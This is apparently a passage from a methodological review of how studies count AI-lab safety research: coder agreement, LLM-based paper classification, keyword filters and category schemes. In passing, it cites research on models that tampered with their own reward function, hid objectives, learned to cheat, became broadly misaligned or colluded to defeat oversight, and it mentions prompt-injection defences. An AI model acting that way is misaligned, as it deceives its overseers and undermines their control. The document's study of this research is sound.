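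The newer evidence, from August 2026, is indirect. Nolan reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff, which found that in 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, and in 2026 it hired about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that the decline coincided with tighter publication rules. Current and former staff whom Nolan interviewed gave other reasons for recent departures, including better-paid offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. The departures are therefore weak evidence of how much research DeepMind withholds.

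Job moves between companies could change which company gets credit for research. A quarter of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year before the analysis went to Anthropic, and another 14% went to OpenAI. If one of them finishes a project after moving and lists only the new employer, all three attribution rules will credit that person's work to the new company, even if most of it was done at DeepMind.

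## How consistently people and language models apply the rules

A rule for classifying papers is clear if readers can tell how to apply it. It is reliable if two readers who apply it separately give the same papers the same labels. It is valid if the labels measure what the reviewer says they measure.

Agreement between readers is evidence that a rule is reliable, but a reliable rule can still count the wrong papers. For example, two readers would hardly ever disagree about a rule that counts every paper with the word "safety" in its title. That rule would include a paper on road safety and miss most research on interpretability. The RAFT rule about motive comes closer to what some readers want to know, though two people can easily disagree about why a paper was written.

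### Measuring agreement

Coders are the people or programs that assign labels. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of papers that two coders label the same way, but it is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If very few papers are about safety, two coders who answer "no" almost every time will nearly always agree, even if they never answer "yes" for the same paper.

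Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each coder assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders each read the same 100 papers.

| | B: safety | B: not safety | Total |
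|---|---|---|---|
| **A: safety** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **A: not safety** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 84 of the 100 papers, so pₒ is 0.84. By chance they would both say "safety" for 0.2 × 0.2 of the papers and "not safety" for 0.8 × 0.8, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. This is much lower than 0.84 and better reflects the problem, because they agreed on only 12 of the 28 papers that at least one coder called "safety".

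Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If both coders had called half of the papers safety research and agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.68. Some researchers therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of papers that the coders put under one label. For the table above, the estimate is 0.32 and AC1 is 0.76. If a review publishes the full table, readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

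### Two disputed labels in the IAPS data

Delaney and colleagues sorted their 80 papers by hand from titles and abstracts. They say they used a language model to check their categories and changed some as a result. But in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post, Oscar Delaney said the team had reviewed GPT-4o's categories and changed them where necessary. The order matters because a person who sees a suggested label first may accept it too readily. The team's methods section gives no rate of agreement among the reviewers or between them and the model.

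Arthur Conmy, the DeepMind researcher who had complained about missing papers, also found two papers that GPT-4o had tagged as mechanistic interpretability. One was *Discovering Agents*, which proposes a formal definition of an agent in terms of cause and effect. The other was Kirchner and colleagues' paper on prover-verifier games, in which one model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. The file gave each paper two labels, and Conmy hadn't looked into which one the team had used.

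Delaney replied that the final category for *Discovering Agents* was "safety by design". Both changes seem reasonable, because neither paper mainly looks inside a model. GPT-4o may have responded to the idea of making a system easier to understand, which both papers loosely share with interpretability. But a definition of agency also fits awkwardly under "safety by design", and another careful reader could have chosen differently.

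| Area | Final IAPS labels | With both papers under interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 30 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 21 |
| Safety by design | 2 | 1 |

If these were the only two differences, the model and the reviewers would have agreed on 78 of 80 papers, or 97.5%. But safety by design, one of the three areas that the team expected to progress slowly without outside support, would have lost half of its papers. The overall agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of agreement in the smallest categories. With only 80 papers, a second person could label them all without seeing the first labels, and the reviewers could publish every disagreement.

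### Keyword filters followed by a model

Strauss and colleagues had 9,439 generative AI papers, far too many to read, so they first searched the titles and abstracts for 23 terms. Some, such as "interpretability" and "oversight", are fairly specific to safety and governance, but others, including "control", "evaluation", "risk" and "testing", are common throughout machine learning. "Value alignment" is redundant because any abstract that contains it also contains "alignment". The search roughly halved the collection. A language model then checked whether each remaining paper concerned safety and reliability, which reduced the number by about two-thirds, to 1,178.

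The fractions given for the two reductions are approximate. Halving 9,439 and then removing two-thirds would leave about 1,570 papers, so one or both steps must have removed more than described. Depending on which fraction is more accurate, the model judged between about 3,500 and 4,700 papers and rejected between about 2,400 and 3,500 of them.

It is also unclear which model did this. Strauss and colleagues name OpenAI's o3-mini in their introduction and in their description of how they sorted papers into categories, but they name o4-mini in their account of the filtering. They may have used both, or one of the names may be a mistake, so anyone trying to repeat the study would have to guess. Another 92 papers in the dataset had no abstract and had to be judged by title alone.

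The review's methods section and appendix report no comparison between the model's labels and human labels. Even a low error rate could matter, because the model rejected so many papers. If 5% of the rejected papers were about safety, the review would have missed about 120 to 180 papers, or 10–15% of its final total. The model could also have accepted papers that weren't about safety, and the published figures don't show which error is more common.

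Someone could do a fairly small check by reading 200 of the rejected papers, chosen at random. If none were safety research, then probably fewer than 1.5% of all the rejected papers are, and the review would have lost at most about 50 papers at this step. The same reader could check a sample of the accepted papers for false positives.

Roytburg and Miller combined the same two methods but tested each. They took 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields, and asked a graduate researcher from each field to review the lists. They searched 102,329 conference papers for these words and found 11,831 that matched. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to judge whether each paper's main topic was safety or ethics, and kept 6,442.

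To test the keywords, Roytburg and Miller labelled 225 papers, a third of them on safety, a third on ethics and a third on neither. The safety keywords found 91% of the safety papers, and the ethics keywords found 80% of the ethics papers. These rates may overstate how well the keywords work on other papers, because the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords.

They also report false-positive rates of 41% for the safety list and 56% for the ethics list. These rates are hard to reconcile with the main search, in which the two lists together matched only 13% of papers from NeurIPS, the conference that the unrelated test papers came from. Perhaps the test counted ethics papers with a safety keyword as errors, or the lists changed between the test and the search. Either way, the published rates probably don't describe how often the keywords matched an ordinary machine-learning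 paper.

Two people judged 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 91% of them and the other with 94%. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 for the agreement between the two people. This looks like plain agreement mislabelled as kappa, because the two agreed on 111 of the 120 papers, which is exactly 0.925. The true kappa would be 0.85 if both had accepted half of the papers, and about 0.77 if both had accepted 80%. Either would still be a good result.

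The test covered papers from ACL, NeurIPS and ICML that had already passed the keyword search, so it can't show which papers the keywords missed. It also can't explain why the model kept 98% of the candidates from ICLR but 53% of those from NeurIPS, although both are general machine-learning conferences.

The method also has a validity problem that the human check doesn't address. After the model had chosen the papers, Roytburg and Miller went back to the keywords to decide how far each paper belonged to safety or ethics. A paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that are on the safety list, which includes "testing" and "validation". If a paper about racial bias matched only "racial bias" and "validation", a program would give it 0.5 every time. The paper would then count as a mixture of the two fields, even if it had nothing to do with safety as either field understands it.

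### Two models and one human judge

Of these studies, *Whose Safety?* reports the most detailed validation. In the first stage, a DeepSeek model assigned all 69,290 papers to one of the four classes. Silva and Oduro told it to choose safety or ethics when unsure, because a later stage could remove papers but not recover them. In the second stage, a later version of the model read the candidates again with instructions of about 4,100 words, including worked examples of borderline cases. It rated how central safety or ethics was to each paper, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the main goal, and papers rated 1 were dropped.

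The later model could record that a paper belonged in another class, but it couldn't move it there. The division between safety and ethics papers therefore depends entirely on the first stage, where the model had shorter instructions and couldn't reason before answering.

Silva and Oduro then repeated both stages on samples of papers with Gemma 4, an open model from Google, using the same instructions.

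| Decision | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop in the first stage | 98% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Which of the four classes | 95% | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Safety or ethics central enough to confirm | 85% | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Mentions harm to people or groups | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Vocabulary used for racial harm | 96% | 0.46 | 0.95 |

The low kappa in the last row is weak evidence against the finding that researchers rarely describe racial harm in safety terms. The two models classified the description of racial harm the same way for 96% of the papers compared, but both put nearly all of those papers under ethics vocabulary, so the agreement expected by chance was also very high.

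The low kappa for confirming papers matters more, because that decision produced the total of 2,182 safety papers. The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how many papers Gemma would have confirmed. With 85% agreement, a kappa of 0.46 requires chance agreement of about 72%. Since the DeepSeek model confirmed 77% of the candidates, Gemma must have confirmed about 90%. At that rate, Gemma would have confirmed roughly 7,500 of the 8,374 candidates as papers on safety and ethics, instead of 6,408. Silva and Oduro don't give the split between safety and ethics, so the effect on the safety total alone is unknown.

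Even 98% agreement in the first stage could still mean many errors, because 2% of the whole corpus is about 1,400 papers and the first stage kept only 8,374. Both models also ran at a setting that lets answers vary between runs, so the same model might classify some borderline papers differently on a second run.

One of the two researchers then judged all 131 cases in which the models disagreed, using only titles and abstracts, and sided with DeepSeek in 96 of them (73%). The researcher agreed with DeepSeek in 29 of the 34 disagreements about whether safety or ethics was central enough to confirm a paper, which supports the smaller total. For the first stage, the researcher agreed with DeepSeek in only 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, DeepSeek had kept a paper that the researcher would have dropped. Some of these papers used "bias" only in its statistical sense. These errors are less worrying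 than they look because the first stage was supposed to keep doubtful papers.

The 73% covers only the hard cases, so it isn't an accuracy rate. The two models agreed on most papers, and nobody checked whether they were right. They read the same abstracts with the same instructions, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. There was also only one human judge, so it is unknown whether another person would have read the definitions the same way. Silva and Oduro acknowledge both limits.

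### A trained classifier with no published error rate

*Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, covers far more papers than the other reviews. It reports about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO trained a machine-learning model to identify which articles in a database of hundreds of millions fit its definition of AI safety.

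ETO's definition is deliberately very broad. According to its documentation, ETO counts reviews and commentary as research and uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, which covers any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives.

ETO warns that its model sometimes produces false positives and that readers should treat the numbers as estimates, but the post gives no error rate. The rate matters a lot because safety research is rare. If it makes up 2% of AI research, the database holds about 2.2 million other AI articles, and wrongly labelling only 1% of them as safety research would add about 22,000 false positives, nearly half of the published total. When the American share of highly cited articles fell by a couple of percentage points relative to Europe's, ETO rightly cautioned that such a small change might not be meaningful.

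| Study | Who or what applied the rules | Comparison with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | The reviewers, with GPT-4o as a check | No figure in the methods section |
| Strauss and colleagues | Keywords, then an OpenAI model | No figure in the methods section or appendix |
| Roytburg and Miller | Keywords, then Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% and 94% agreement with two people on 120 papers |
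| *Whose Safety?* | Two versions of a DeepSeek model | One person sided with 73% of the labels that a second model disputed |
| ETO | A model trained for the task | No figure in the post |

### How people and models did on the RAFT task

In 2021, Alex and colleagues tested whether models could recognise research on the safety of transformative AI. Models and crowd workers received the labelling rule and 50 labelled examples. The models then labelled 1,639 items, and the workers labelled 100 of them. The most common answer among five workers counted as the human answer.

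The scores are F1 scores. For one label, F1 combines precision (how many of the papers given that label deserve it) with recall (how many of the papers that deserve it received it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Alex and colleagues averaged the F1 for "safety research" and the F1 for "not safety research".

| Coder | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, with examples | .656 |
| GPT-2 | .612 |
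| Crowd workers | .609 |
| AdaBoost, a simple method based on word counts | .556 |
| GPT-3, without examples | .362 |
| Most common label every time | .344 |

The two classes were nearly equal in size, judging by the score for always giving the most common label, so random guessing would score about .5. Neither the workers nor GPT-3 did very well by comparison. GPT-3's small lead is uncertain because the workers labelled few papers. Alex and colleagues attribute the workers' trouble to a lack of expertise in AI safety, since the workers beat GPT-3 on most of the other tasks.

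The RAFT scores are now mainly of historical interest. Gemini agreed with Roytburg and Miller's annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, although deciding whether a paper is mainly about safety or ethics is probably easier than judging its motive. The RAFT scores also measure agreement with Riedel and Deibel's bibliography, which included DeepMind's robustness papers more readily than similar work from elsewhere, so a coder who treated both alike would have lost points.

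### Abstracts that advertise safety

Titles and abstracts are the main evidence in all of these studies, and authors write them partly to persuade readers that the work matters. Two abstracts could describe the same method of making a chatbot follow instructions, but one might end with the finding that users preferred the new model, and the other with the claim that the method is a step towards safe and aligned AI. A person in a hurry would probably count only the second as safety research, and so would a language model. They would agree, so kappa would be high, but both would be relying on a sentence that doesn't describe what the method does.

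Better instructions only partly solve this. Roytburg and Miller told Gemini to ignore keywords and look for a paper's core focus, and Silva and Oduro's second stage removes papers that treat safety as a side note. Both should exclude a paper that mentions safety only at the end of its abstract. But if an author presents safety as the main purpose from the first line, someone reading only the abstract has no reason to doubt it.

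Coders who trust the abstracts could agree on every paper and still greatly distort a comparison of companies. Suppose two companies each publish 100 papers on training chatbots, and 20 of each company's papers reduce harm. The first company also presents half of its other 80 papers as safety work, while the second does so for none. The coders would count 60 safety papers for the first company and 20 for the second.

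Abstracts can also mislead by omitting relevant details. The human judge in *Whose Safety?* found four papers that concerned Black communities, although the model had recorded none. An abstract might, for example, mention only "dark-skinned patients". A safety paper with a purely technical abstract could be missed in the same way.

Reviewers could measure how much the wording matters by deleting the sentences about safety from a sample of abstracts and labelling them again. They would then need to read in full any paper whose label changed. Silva and Oduro plan to recode some papers from the full text. Delaney and colleagues read beyond the abstract when they were unsure whether to include a paper, but they are unlikely to have been unsure about a paper whose abstract confidently presented it as safety research.

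## How category schemes create and remove apparent gaps

Two readers can agree about every paper and still report different gaps if they sort the papers into different categories. Suppose a company trains a small model to deceive its users and then studies how to detect the deception. One scheme has a category for deliberately misaligned models, and this is the only paper in it, so the area looks neglected. Another scheme has no such category and groups the paper with evaluations, so no gap appears.

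### Four meanings of "gap"

Someone who says that companies have left a gap in their research may mean that the companies published nothing on a topic, that the topic gets a small share of their papers, that they publish less on it than others do, or that they publish less on it than the risk warrants. These claims need different evidence.

| Meaning | What a reviewer needs | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | *Whose Safety?* |
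|---|---|---|---|---|
| No papers | A search and a category that would have revealed them | Yes, within their search | For a few topics | Yes, for abstracts |
| A small share | A suitable total to divide by | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Less than others publish | A second group, with the same search and categories | No | Partly | Not for companies |
| Less than the risk warrants | Estimates of the harm, of what research could achieve, and of all existing work | No | No | No |

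Delaney and colleagues counted only company papers, so they can't show that companies publish less than anyone else. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's post, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea nevertheless took the small total as strong evidence that most safety research comes from outside the leading companies. He guessed that outsiders might have written more than 90 papers on unlearning alone. Ryan Greenblatt, lead author of the one control paper that the reviewers knew of, replied that counting papers wasn't a good strategy, though he thought outside research had probably contributed more to safety overall. Both could be right, but neither had a count of outside papers based on the IAPS rules.

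Strauss and colleagues' comparison of companies with universities is better evidence for the third meaning, although they searched some companies more thoroughly than others. They also switch between meanings. Their introduction claims that only academic researchers now pay attention to ethics and bias, which implies that companies publish nothing on these topics, but their findings section claims only that such research is far more prominent at universities. Their chart of paper counts omits figures below ten, so readers can't tell a small number from zero.

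*Whose Safety?* reports a finding of "no papers" more carefully. Silva and Oduro found no safety papers that name Black communities, but they give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.18% for the true share and note that it doesn't cover classification mistakes.

Their conference figures allow a rough version of the comparison that IAPS lacks. Multi-agent safety accounts for 19 of the conference safety papers, or 0.9%. At the same rate, a set of 80 company papers would contain 0.7 on average, and would contain none about half the time. Finding none is therefore poor evidence that companies neglect the topic more than other researchers do. Model organisms account for 3 of the conference papers (0.1%) and 1 of the company papers (1.3%), so the companies' share is larger. The comparison is rough because the two collections cover different years and the conference papers include some from companies.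 The whole field may be doing too little on both topics, but that depends on how much research the risks warrant.

### Recomputing the IAPS shares

The next table gives the published IAPS counts and shows how the shares change if a stricter reviewer classifies human feedback, or both human feedback and robustness, as product development instead of safety research.

| Area | Papers | Share of all 80 | Without human feedback (49) | Without robustness either (39) |
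|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | 39% | – | – |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | 39% | 49% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | 20% | – |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | 18% | 23% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
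| Control | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Interpretability's share rises from 24% to 49% with no additional papers. A funder who saw only the last column might think that companies had concentrated on interpretability and neglected everything else. The smaller areas' shares also roughly double, although each area still has at most three papers.

Merging categories can remove an apparent gap. Power-seeking, honest AI and model organisms together have 7 papers, or 9% of the total, which is close to the figure for evaluations. Merging them would be reasonable, since all three areas deal largely with models that might deceive people or pursue goals of their own. Delaney and colleagues mention an overlap between power-seeking and model organisms.

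Other schemes make similar mergers. *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists model organisms under red-teaming, next to the detection of dangerous capabilities. If IAPS had similarly put its one model-organisms paper under evaluations, the evaluations area would have had 10 papers and there would have been no model-organisms gap to report. The post also puts power-seeking, deceptive alignment and reward hacking under a single heading, but it gives multi-agent alignment its own, so a count based on this scheme could still show a gap there.

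*Whose Safety?* gives totals for 19 subdomains and for seven broader groups in the same table, which shows the effect of merging subdomains. Model organisms, control and biorisk have 6 papers in total. All three belong to a group with 259 papers, 11.9% of the safety class, so the group totals don't show that these topics are rare.

Splitting a large category can change which area ranks first. If a reviewer divided the 31 human-feedback papers into ordinary feedback training and scalable oversight, and neither part had more than 18, interpretability would become the largest area. The IAPS team published its list of papers and their categories, so anyone can try this split.

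Combining the companies also hides differences between them. Delaney and colleagues' discussion of interpretability attributes 12 of 17 papers to Anthropic. Their table gives 19 papers, so the 17 is probably left over from an earlier count. OpenAI and DeepMind therefore had at most 7 interpretability papers between them in the data, although the search missed several of DeepMind's. A funder who reads that "companies" publish plenty of interpretability research could miss that most of the papers counted came from Anthropic.

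Interpretability is the largest or second-largest area in every version of the count above. The seven smallest areas together have 11 papers, fewer than interpretability alone, and merging or splitting those seven doesn't change their total. Four papers would have to move from interpretability to the small areas to make the totals equal. Multi-agent safety and control have no papers, so their shares are zero whatever the denominator, but either zero would disappear if a reviewer merged that area with a larger one. Whether human feedback leads, how the small areas rank and whether model organisms appears as a separate gap all depend on the scheme.

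### What a single label leaves out

Delaney and colleagues put each paper in only one area, so an area that many papers address can still have none assigned to it if each paper fits another area slightly better.

Multi-agent safety is especially likely to lose papers to other categories. For example, IAPS lists debate between models under human feedback, and attacks by one AI system on another under robustness. The reviewers point out that collusion between models, a multi-agent problem, could defeat debate and other plans in which one model checks another.

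Consider ten invented papers. Four are mainly about human feedback, and two of those study debate and report on collusion. Three are about interpretability, including one on detecting lies. One of two robustness papers covers attacks by other AI systems, and the only evaluation tests a group of agents. A reviewer could count them in three ways:

| Area | Best fit only | Every label that applies | Fractional labels |
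|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Robustness | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Evaluations | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **10** | **15** | **10** |

Fractional labels work like fractional counting of authors. A paper with *k* labels adds 1/*k* to each of its areas, so the area totals still add up to the number of papers. Multi-agent safety goes from no papers to joint first place when papers can have multiple labels, and to third place when those labels are counted fractionally.

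Multiple labels are better for a funder who wants to know whether a company works on a topic at all, but they can make every area look well studied. Delaney and colleagues note that much safety research is in some sense relevant to power-seeking, so a generous reader could give that label to most of the 80 papers. A reviewer could prevent this by adding a second label only if the paper reports a result on the second topic. Fractional labels are better for comparing shares, although a paper that covers two topics thoroughly counts as only half a paper on each. Reviewers could record a main label and any secondary ones, then publish both sets of totals, with little extra work. *Whose Safety?* allows several labels for a paper's methods and evidence, but only one main subdomain.

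*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic, describes an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function. The IAPS team discusses the paper under power-seeking and mentions its overlap with model organisms. The model-organisms category contains only one paper. If that paper is the study of deceptive models that the team cites there, counting Denison's paper under both categories would have doubled the number of model-organisms papers.

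Strauss and colleagues list Denison's paper as research on sycophancy, which they define as a post-deployment risk, along with persuasiveness and addictiveness. But they put reward hacking under alignment, a category whose name includes the words "pre-deployment". The paper fits both definitions, and the classifier could choose only one. The same overlap may explain why the classifier put several other behavioural papers under alignment.

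Strauss and colleagues argue that companies concentrate on pre-deployment research and neglect what happens after release. Each sycophancy paper classified under alignment instead of post-deployment risks strengthens both parts of that argument. If a company had 20 alignment papers and 4 post-deployment papers, moving 4 papers from alignment to post-deployment would change the ratio from 5 to 1 to 2 to 1. The number of papers affected is probably small. Strauss and colleagues' keyword search for behavioural topics found only about 6 company papers after adjustment for authorship, and most of the matching papers from companies and universities combined weren't classified as safety research.

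The classifier was not necessarily wrong about these papers. Sycophancy can arise in training, when human raters reward flattering answers, and cause harm after release, when users believe the flattery. The categories mix a paper's topic with a stage in the model's life cycle, so a paper about both has no correct category. Separate labels for topic and stage would solve this.

### The claim that 4% of company papers cover high-risk areas

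Because sycophancy papers were scattered across categories, Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers in all categories for keywords. They did the same for medicine, finance and other high-risk areas. They found matches in 67 of 1,527 company papers (4.4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6.1%), all adjusted for authorship. The table breaks down these counts and shows how many of the matching papers from both groups counted as safety research.

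| Area | Companies | Universities | Counted as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) | 26% |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) | 38% |
| Accuracy | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) | 55% |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) | 18% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) | 85% |
| Behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) | 28% |
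| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) | 94% |

The rows add up to 70 and 220 instead of 67 and 217, presumably because of rounding or because a few papers match more than one list.

The denominator is all generative AI research, including work with no connection to safety. A company could lower its percentage just by publishing more papers on faster text generation. This denominator makes sense for asking how companies divide their published research, but not for asking what their safety researchers neglect.

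The last column can be used to estimate roughly what share of safety research these areas make up. About 114 of the 290 matching papers count as safety research, and the two groups have 693 safety papers in total, so these areas account for about 16% of safety papers. If the column's percentages apply equally to both groups, the share is about 12% for companies and 19% for universities. Companies still have the lower share, but 12% looks much less like severe neglect than 4% does.

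The estimate also means that about 60% of the matching papers are not safety research. A paper on predicting share prices, for example, would match "financial" without addressing the risks of using AI in finance. The 4% figure is therefore too high as a measure of research on the risks themselves.

The published keyword list also misses many relevant papers. The medical terms cover hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so an abstract that mentions only patients or diagnosis wouldn't match. The behavioural terms include "addictive", "persuasion" and "sycophancy", but nothing about companionship or emotional dependence. Strauss and colleagues report that no paper covered the risk of people forming relationships with AI, but this is weak evidence of a gap if they relied on this list.

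The comparison with universities also depends heavily on which areas are listed. Removing medicine and finance leaves shares of 3.4% for companies and 3.7% for universities. Removing misinformation as well puts companies ahead, at 2.9% against 2.2%. There is no good reason to leave out misinformation, but the universities' lead comes from only three of the eight areas. Medicine is a questionable test of companies' priorities because many universities have medical schools. On accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, the companies' share is twice the universities'.

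Counting citations instead of papers barely changes the percentages. The company papers in the table have 5,267 citations, 4.4% of all citations to the companies' generative AI research, and the university papers have 5,028, or 6.4%. The companies therefore have a smaller percentage than the universities but a slightly higher total, from less than a third as many papers. In medicine, nine company papers have 1,239 citations, while 53 university papers have 880. A few famous papers could account for most of these citations, so the totals don't show that companies study the risks more thoroughly.

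Under each of these counts, companies devote only a small share of their generative AI papers to these areas. It is much less certain that companies neglect them more than universities do.

### From few papers to a case for outside funding

People often cite a low count of publications on a topic to argue for spending money on it. They assume that the companies really published little on the topic, did little unpublished work on it, and will continue to do little of either. They also assume that nobody else is doing enough and that more money would help.

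The first assumption can fail because of the search or the single-label rule, as with DeepMind's multi-agent research. For unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues consider companies' incentives. If a company has little to gain from a topic, a low paper count probably means it is doing little work on it. If the topic could improve its products, the company may be doing the work and keeping it private. Delaney and colleagues therefore reasonably interpret the three papers on honest AI differently from the two on safety by design.

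However, their method can also be tested on areas with many papers, and it does badly on interpretability, the second-largest area. Delaney and colleagues say that few customers notice such research and that its commercial benefits are indirect. They see some advantages in hiring and compliance, but add that companies may fear the research will bring burdensome regulation sooner. Someone who knew only these incentives would hardly expect so many papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain the number instead, but they left companies' values out of the analysis because they couldn't tell how values would affect the choice of research.

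A company can also have incentives both for and against the same kind of research. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to avoid model organisms because a deliberately deceptive model could alarm the public and encourage regulation. A court might also be more likely to find a company negligent if the company had known about a danger. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post, sanyer, answered that the effect on regulation depends on what companies expect to find. If researchers struggled to produce misaligned models, that would suggest that alignment was easier than feared and weaken the case for regulation.

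The same commenter asked why control was not among the predicted gaps, since it had no papers and companies seemed to have little incentive to study it. The reviewers left it out because they thought companies might adopt control if outsiders showed that it worked. That reason applies in part to safety by design too, because the reviewers think governments might require safety by design if it produced promising results. The choice of three gaps therefore depended on paper counts, companies' incentives, and a judgment about which obstacles would last.

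Even if companies do little work on a topic now and in the future, others may already be doing enough. For example, a comparison limited to companies would miss ARIA's investment in safety by design.

The last assumption is that funding would produce useful results. Two papers in a category could mean that researchers have overlooked a good idea, or that they have considered it and rejected it. Safety by design also includes agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely enough to build safer systems on them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, historically one of its main supporters, moved away from this research because it grew pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Another branch, whole brain emulation, would model AI closely on the human brain. Delaney and colleagues advise great caution there, partly because such systems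 might be conscious.

Delaney and colleagues don't claim to have shown that a zero in their table is a reason to fund a topic. A reader who treats it as one is adding the assumptions needed to reach that conclusion.

### The three predicted gaps in 2025 and 2026

Delaney and colleagues predicted that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design might progress slowly without outside support. The prediction is hard to test because outsiders did support some of the work. Finding out whether an area's share has grown would require a new count under the same rules, since a few later company papers can show only that the area is no longer empty.

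The prediction looks weakest for model organisms. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams try to discover it. This closely matches the IAPS definition. MacDiarmid and colleagues' study of models that had learned to cheat could also count. The IAPS team had allowed for this, noting that Anthropic researchers pioneered the approach and might continue it despite the incentives.

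OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is evidence that Anthropic wasn't the only company interested in model organisms. The researchers trained models on bad advice in narrow areas, found that the models became misaligned more broadly, and looked inside them for the cause. If each paper can have only one label, a reviewer could easily label this one interpretability, which would leave OpenAI's contribution out of the count for model organisms.

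*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on multi-agent safety by Google DeepMind researchers, argues that very general capabilities might first appear in groups of cooperating agents, and proposes rules and safeguards for the markets in which such agents would interact. The title contains "safety", so a search like the one IAPS used would probably find it. The paper doesn't test its safeguards, so it is only a modest sign of progress. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident might also count.

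Whether a paper counts as safety by design can depend on which of two IAPS definitions a reviewer applies. The summary describes new ways to build intrinsically safe systems, while the main text specifies alternatives to deep learning. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes a protective layer around an ordinary language model that stops hidden instructions, such as those in an email, from taking control of an agent's actions. It arguably fits the summary's definition, since the protection comes from the system's design rather than the model's behaviour. It doesn't fit the main text's definition, because the underlying model is still built with deep learning.
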